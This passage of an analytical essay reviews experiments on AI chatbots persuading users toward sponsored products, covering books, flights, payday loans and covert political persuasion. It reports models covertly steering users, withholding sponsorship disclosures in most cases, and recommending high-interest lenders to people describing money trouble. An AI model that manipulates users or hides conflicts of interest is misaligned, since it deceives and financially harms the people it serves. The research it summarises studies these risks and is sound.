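| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

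If users had chosen at random, 20% of their choices would have been sponsored. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference, but the share of sponsored choices more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade. The labels made no significant difference either, though they may still have an effect. The estimates are also compatible with a reduction of about 12 percentage points, and the labelled and unlabelled versions ran in separate studies two weeks apart.

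The chatbots praised the sponsored books almost every time. But the tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly, so the chatbots apparently didn't need to oversell the sponsored books much.

Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. People valued the books a chatbot had talked them into about as much as other people valued theirs, but persuasion didn't make them keener to have a book. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups after participants learned which books were sponsored.

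In this experiment, persuasion moved choices from some books to others and probably didn't increase total sales. Sellers would pay more for a placement that shifts choices their way, and an ad-only firm could collect that money as easily as a marketplace could. The marketplace would gain little extra commission.

However, a poor choice cost participants at most a dollar, and people may resist more when they are spending $120 of their own money. The chatbots also drew the sponsored books from the closest matches to each request, so they never had to sell a cookbook to someone who wanted a thriller. The losing shoe seller in the model has a harder task because it must win over people who would not buy its shoe at the going price.

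*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied what chatbots recommend when their owner's interests conflict with the user's. In the study, 23 models acted as flight-booking assistants for a company that earned an extra commission on certain airlines' tickets. Their instructions encouraged them to favour those airlines but did not require it. Each model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one at about twice the price, and 18 of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

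In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight that was not sponsored. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and on average the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices or flight times. The experiments show how readily models will steer users toward sponsored options, but they had no real customers, so they don't measure how often people would choose those options.

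Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the expensive sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53%. When they added a short request to the user's message, asking for a neutral comparison table of every flight and then the cheapest acceptable one, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero.

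Besides asking for a table, the user tells the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and the sponsored flight always cost more. But asking the model to disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines worked nearly as well, with rates of 3.7% and 1.5%. Asking it to act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective, with rates of 20.1% and 16.5%.

A user has to suspect bias before making such a request, and only 22.3% of the people who talked to the unlabelled persuading chatbot in the book experiment reported any. A rule like "pick the cheapest" also doesn't help someone choosing between novels, or between two pairs of shoes at the same price.

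### How much comes from knowing the user

The persuading chatbots in the book experiment worked within a single conversation, and the sponsored books were chosen at random. Even without a detailed user model, the chatbots' steering nearly tripled the share of sponsored choices compared with the search page.

The chatbots used what people told them, tying sponsored books to the reader's stated interests 65 percentage points more often than other books. Conversations with more of this tailoring were also more likely to end with the reader choosing a sponsored book. The association was about 12 points, compared with 21 for adding caveats to the alternatives and 19 for describing them flatly. But this doesn't establish that tailoring persuaded readers, because the chatbots chose their own tactics, and a keen reader who says a lot may both give a chatbot more to tailor to and be easier to persuade.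 A proper test has to vary what the writer of the message knows about the reader and keep everything else the same.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested targeted appeals for donations to charity. Each participant read six short appeals for cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Some appeals were generic, some were targeted to the participant's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were deliberately targeted to somebody with a different profile. People wrote half of the appeals and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half.

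In the first experiment, with 658 participants, appeals with the right profile raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642 participants, appeals with the right profile raised 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals and 11.0% for those with the wrong profile. The gain over generic appeals was about 23%, but the sums were very small.

The second experiment is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because Caffier and colleagues reused the AI-written appeals from the first. They replaced only the human-written ones, asking writers to appeal to people like themselves. They found no sign that AI-written appeals benefited more from tailoring than human-written ones did. In both experiments, participants rated AI appeals tailored to the right profile about as persuasive as generic AI appeals. They rated those tailored to the wrong profile lower, at 4.55 out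 of 7 in the second experiment, compared with 4.94 for generic ones.

In those ratings, text tailored to a correct guess about the reader scored no higher than untailored text, and text tailored to a wrong guess scored lower. A firm with a poor user model would do better to show everyone the same text. A good user model would prevent wrong guesses, but so would not tailoring the text at all.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested ads for an invented phone. In the first study, 400 people saw one-line ads that either GPT-3.5 or a human had written. Each ad targeted people high in one personality trait, either openness (an interest in new ideas and experiences) or neuroticism (a tendency to worry).

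People high in openness who saw the AI ad aimed at them rated their likelihood of buying the phone at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for everyone else who saw it. People high in neuroticism gave a lower rating than others did after seeing the ad aimed at them, 3.77 against 4.15, though that difference was not statistically significant. Because these figures compare different people reading the same ad, the openness result doesn't prove that tailoring worked. People who like new things may be keener on a new phone whatever the ad says.

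The second study used ads that were not personalized. Another 800 people each chose between an AI-made ad and a human-made one, both built on the same general appeal, such as expert endorsement or popularity. They chose the AI ad 59.1% of the time. In the first study, when people chose among all four tailored ads, they picked an AI-written one 51.1% of the time.

The second study shows that AI can write effective ads without knowing anything about the reader. Comparing it with the first does not establish that general persuasion beats personalization, because the second study also used newer models and gave each ad its own picture, whereas all the ads in the first had shared one. Meguellati and colleagues say that the two studies do not allow a direct statistical comparison.

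A standalone ad network could also generate short texts like these, with a different ad for each person. An assistant might have an advantage if remembering users made them more willing to follow its suggestions. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with 992 people, who talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version remembered the earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire about the person, and a third had no information about the person.

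Most outcomes did not differ between the versions. People felt equally close to all three and found them equally useful. In a final task about unusual uses for a household object, people who had talked to the version with memory accepted slightly more of the AI's plausible suggestions (0.17 standard deviations), but were no more likely to accept impossible ones. The difference came from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for the number of outcomes tested.

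After the first conversation, people in both personalized groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people in the group without personalization. In the memory group, this can't have been a reaction to being remembered, because the chatbot had no earlier conversation to draw on. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the instructions to personalize were the cause. The gap narrowed over the following days for the questionnaire group.

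The version with memory may also have drawn out more information. People in every group shared more personal details from day to day, but the increase was faster in the group that used this version. If that holds outside the study, memory helps an assistant build a more precise user model, which would improve matching even if it didn't make the assistant more persuasive.

Other research has found mixed results. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 out-argued human debaters when it had demographic information about the other person, and large studies in which tailored messages did little better than strong generic ones. Akbulut and colleagues report that Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that personalization had only a small effect on political persuasion compared with model size, further training and instructions to use particular rhetorical strategies. A company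 can use all three to make its assistant more persuasive without collecting data about its users.

None of these experiments found a gain near 60%. The alternative threshold, winning over one in 40 of the people who would otherwise never buy, looks easier to reach. The persuading chatbot raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points over the neutral one. If knowing the user better had added even a tenth of that, the extra 3.4 points would have amounted to more than one person in 40.

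But the comparison is too generous, because someone choosing between five suitable novels has weak preferences. Precision costs an ad firm little when preferences are weak, since most shoppers would accept either product and both sellers bid for them. The loss is large when shoppers clearly prefer one product, and persuasion is least likely to sway those shoppers. Whether personalized persuasion could make an ad-only firm want precision therefore depends on how well it works on people with strong preferences, which no experiment described here has measured.

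### Why eight weeks of covert persuasion did so little

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people in three US states a chatbot to use as an everyday assistant. After about four weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue covertly against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly.

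Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month changed by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income, even after Velez and colleagues added an economic news story and suggested topics to the app to create more. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered the subject. When the chatbot did mention it, it used a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversations.

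Users who gave the chatbot more openings to raise the subject weren't persuaded more either. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have such openings. The third of users with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

The covert bookselling chatbot did much better, raising the share of sponsored choices from 26.8% to 40.7% in one session. A person who asks for a recommendation has already given the chatbot a reason to suggest products, and chooses before the effect can fade. A choice between unfamiliar novels is also easier to influence than an opinion about government policy. The political experiment is therefore weak evidence about someone who asks an assistant for running shoes. It is better evidence about an assistant that recommends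 shoes during conversations about something else, and it suggests that this would sell few shoes.

It could also drive users away from the assistant. People with the covert chatbot rated it as more biased, and were less willing to keep using it, than people with the ordinary one. Both differences were a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. They did not use it significantly less during the study, but Velez and colleagues were paying them to use it. A company that depends on subscriptions would have more to lose from this than an ad network.

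### Where a user model could add most

Most research on personalization concerns the choice of argument, such as whether a religious reader responds better to a religious appeal. The measured gains are small and inconsistent. An assistant with a long memory could personalize in other ways that an ad writer with a demographic profile could not.

Knowing a user can help an assistant choose when to suggest a product. For example, it may know that a user bought running shoes in March, has run three times a week since then and has a race in six weeks. Suggesting new shoes then is partly matching the user with a product they need, since the old pair is probably worn out, but the same knowledge would also help to sell an expensive pair to someone who is nervous about the race.

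The political experiment offers weak evidence that timing matters. About a quarter of the participants had a conversation that offered an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, and among them covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall effect. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this as causal, because those participants may have differed from the others in other ways. None of the commercial experiments let a chatbot choose when to make its pitch.

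A user model could also reveal when someone is vulnerable. Wu and colleagues told models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest, and then had a user describe money problems. GPT-5.1 recommended a lender in 71% of trials. In the replication by Maier and colleagues, the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the ten open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Those counts come from a search for lenders' names and a few loan terms, so they include a few replies that warned against the loans.

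The users in these tests mentioned their money problems in the same message, so the models had that information without needing memory. The tests show that many models will promote a harmful product to someone in financial trouble when instructed to. They don't show whether people would take the loan, or whether an assistant that remembered someone's earlier difficulties would sell more by bringing them up again.

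Wu and colleagues found that a user's apparent wealth had a large effect on steering. On average, the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to well-off users 64.1% of the time and to poorer users 48.6% of the time. The models inferred users' circumstances from details in their requests. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 but only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus.

Maier and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with different combinations of user wealth and company commission, stating both figures outright. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate of sponsored recommendations by about 80 points, but raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by 7 points at most.

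This kind of knowledge is worth more to an integrated platform than to an ad-only firm. In the flight tests, the sponsored ticket cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. At a 10% commission, the platform would earn $135 on the sponsored ticket and $60 on the other, using the midpoint of each price range. An assistant that knows which users can afford the expensive ticket can recommend it only to them, rather than lose sales by recommending it to users who can't. An ad-only firm would benefit only through higher bids from the airlines.

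The models behaved this way without being told to consider wealth, and poorer users got better recommendations as a result. A company that trained its assistant to maximize commission might get a similar pattern for a commercial reason, since people rarely buy what they can't afford.

### Who writes the words

All of this requires someone with a financial interest to control what the user reads. OpenAI has promised that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers, which rules out most of it. In the book experiment, the closest match to ChatGPT's ads is the chatbot that put sponsored books first and described them neutrally. It did not sell significantly more of them than the search page did. As long as OpenAI keeps ads and answers separate, it can use what it knows about users to choose an ad, but the seller writes the text that has to persuade them.

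A company could build a less restrained system, like the one in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026), where the platform offers advertisers a menu of recommendation strengths at different prices. The platform strengthens a recommendation by altering the activity of more of the model's artificial neurons, which makes the brand more prominent in the answer. If knowing the user made a recommendation of a given strength more effective, the firm could charge for the improvement directly instead of relying on the runner-up's bid. It would then have a reason to invest in more precise targeting even if it earned no commission.

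As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented commercial system that auctioned space inside the generated text. The technical obstacle is small, since *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that prompting a model to include ads in its responses lowered its scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%. Trust is probably the larger obstacle. Meguellati and colleagues report that, in research on personalized ads inside chatbot responses, people trusted the chatbot less when it disclosed the ads.

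OpenAI's Sponsored Agents may allow more persuasion without changing ChatGPT's answers. They let a seller's AI hold a whole conversation with a shopper. This is closer to the labelled persuading chatbot than to an ad under an answer. More than half of the people who talked to that chatbot chose a sponsored book, despite the warning and the labels.

A Sponsored Agent has a weaker position than the chatbot in the experiment, though. That chatbot was the participants' only guide to the catalogue, so it could make the other books sound dull. A shoe seller's agent can criticize rival shoes, but the shopper can go back to ChatGPT and ask about them. The shopper also knows from the start that the agent represents the seller.

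If these agents sell well, a click becomes worth more to every seller that has an agent, including the runner-up in the auction. OpenAI's ad revenue would then rise even if it took no share of the sales. That alone would not give OpenAI a reason to know its users better, because an agent that sells well to strangers raises the bids just as much. But if OpenAI began to share what it knows about the user with the agents, better knowledge could make every seller's agent more persuasive. An ad-only company would then have a reason, missing from the two-seller model, to invest in precision. For now, OpenAI keeps the agents separate from the user's earlier conversations, so a shopper with a bad knee has to tell the agent about it.
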